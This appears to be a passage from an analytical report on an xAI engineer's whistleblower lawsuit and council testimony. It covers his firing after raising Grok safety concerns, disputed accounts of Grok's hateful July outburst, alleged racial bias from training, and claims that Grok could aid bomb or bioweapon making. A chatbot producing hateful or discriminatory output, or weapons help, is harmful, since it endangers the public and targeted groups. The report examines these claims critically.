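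Kim joined when xAI had about 30 employees. He built one platform for collecting training data and another for inspecting models' behaviour, running evaluations and automating deployment. From December 2024 he reported to co-founder Jimmy Ba. Kim says he complained that month about xAI putting too few people and resources into safety. In January 2025 he warned that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons, and in July he proposed stronger tests for biological risks and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. Ba allegedly answered such concerns with "AI safety is useless" and resisted guardrails for Grok 4.

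Kim does not describe how xAI reviewed changes to Grok's prompt, so his allegations are only indirect evidence about the February and May changes. If they are true, a senior manager saw safety checks as a nuisance, and staff under such a manager might find it easier to skip a review. But careless deployments also happen at plenty of companies with cautious managers.

In August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, Ba allegedly misrepresented a coding model, Grok Code 1, to avoid testing that EU law required, until Musk intervened. Kim does not name the test or the false statement. If something like this happened, it shows a weakness in all four laws, because a regulator would have first heard about the model from the company misrepresenting it.

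Kim also disputes xAI's explanation of the July failure. The company blamed an update that accidentally restored retired instructions, while the complaint attributes the failure to "clumsy and inappropriate instructions" meant to overcome a possible bias in the Grok 4 models. One of the retired instructions told the bot not to fear offending the politically correct. Both accounts could be right if someone wrote those instructions to counter what Musk called "woke" answers and the update later restored them by accident. The accounts conflict only if Kim means that someone deliberately activated the instructions on 7 July. The complaint doesn't identify the instructions or their author, or explain how Kim knows their purpose. It also ties them to Grok 4, which xAI released a day after the bot's outburst.

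Later in July, after the bot's hateful replies, Kim moved to the safety team full time. He and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, had been studying Grok's political bias and its treatment of racial groups since June. By Kim's account, they found that the latest model systematically discriminated against certain groups because of how xAI trained it. He sent the legal department a written report in August and later presented his findings to Musk. He gives no figures, and the report isn't attached, so outsiders can't judge the finding. If accurate, it supports the critics who said in July that a prompt alone could not explain Grok's behaviour.

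On 12 September Musk allegedly told Kim that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric used to evaluate xAI's models and that Ba couldn't. Three days later, shortly before Kim and Hendrycks were due to demonstrate their work, Ba fired Kim, saying the safety project was "not working out". Hendrycks joined the meeting by phone and objected. Less than four weeks earlier, xAI had published its promise to protect employees who raised concerns. The complaint adds that most of the safety team later left.

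The court will have to decide why Ba fired Kim, not whether Grok was safe. The main California statute Kim relies on requires him to have had reasonable cause to believe he was reporting a violation of law, so his lawyers connect his warnings to statutes on weapons information, discrimination and misleading consumers. An engineer who had objected to the May edit only because it broke xAI's review rule would have had a weaker case, since breaking a company rule isn't usually illegal. If Kim shows that his complaints contributed to his dismissal, xAI must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway.

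eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reported in June that no court had tested the claims and that xAI and SpaceX had not immediately responded to requests for comment. Local coverage of the October hearing mentions no ruling or settlement. If the case continues, each side can demand documents from the other. Kim's lawyers have a reason to ask for records of the July update, because they dispute xAI's account of it in the complaint, but they have less reason to ask about February and May. The judge could keep any documents confidential, and a settlement could end the case before either side produces them.

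### The New York City Council hearing

Kim repeated some of his allegations to the New York City Council on 16 October 2026. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports that xAI had missed an earlier hearing and attended this one only after a subpoena. Kim testified that three of xAI's 200 technical employees worked on AI safety training during his time there. Those figures must date from later in his employment, since the whole company had about 30 people when he arrived. They roughly match the earlier second-hand report of a two- or three-person safety team, but both accounts may come from the same circle of former staff.

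Some of Kim's testimony went beyond the complaint. He said the company had pressured him to bypass safety features, according to Kang (2026) in *xAI Safety*. EFE's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX* reports that he said xAI considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable. Neither report gives details or mentions testimony about the 2025 prompt changes.

Kim now runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks co-founded. Kim therefore has a professional interest in the subject as well as a financial interest in the lawsuit, and his most important witness is a colleague. His account may still be true, but support from Hendrycks is weaker evidence than support from someone with no tie to Kim, or from a document written at the time. The August 2025 report to the legal department would be such a document.

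The company's witness, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, its senior manager of global government affairs, testified under oath that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and of his allegations. By then the lawsuit had been public for four months. Kang reports that Julie Menin, the council's speaker, told reporters afterwards, "I believe she is lying even under oath." Menin offered no proof in that report, and a large company may well discuss a lawsuit only with its lawyers. But it is surprising that nobody briefed the witness, because CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* had said that council members were expected to ask about protections for whistleblowers. The company had still not answered Kim's allegations in substance.

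Menin has introduced a bill that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. The bill could encourage someone at xAI to report an illegal upload of users' data, but it would offer no reward to an employee for identifying who edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 unless that edit broke a law that carries a fine.
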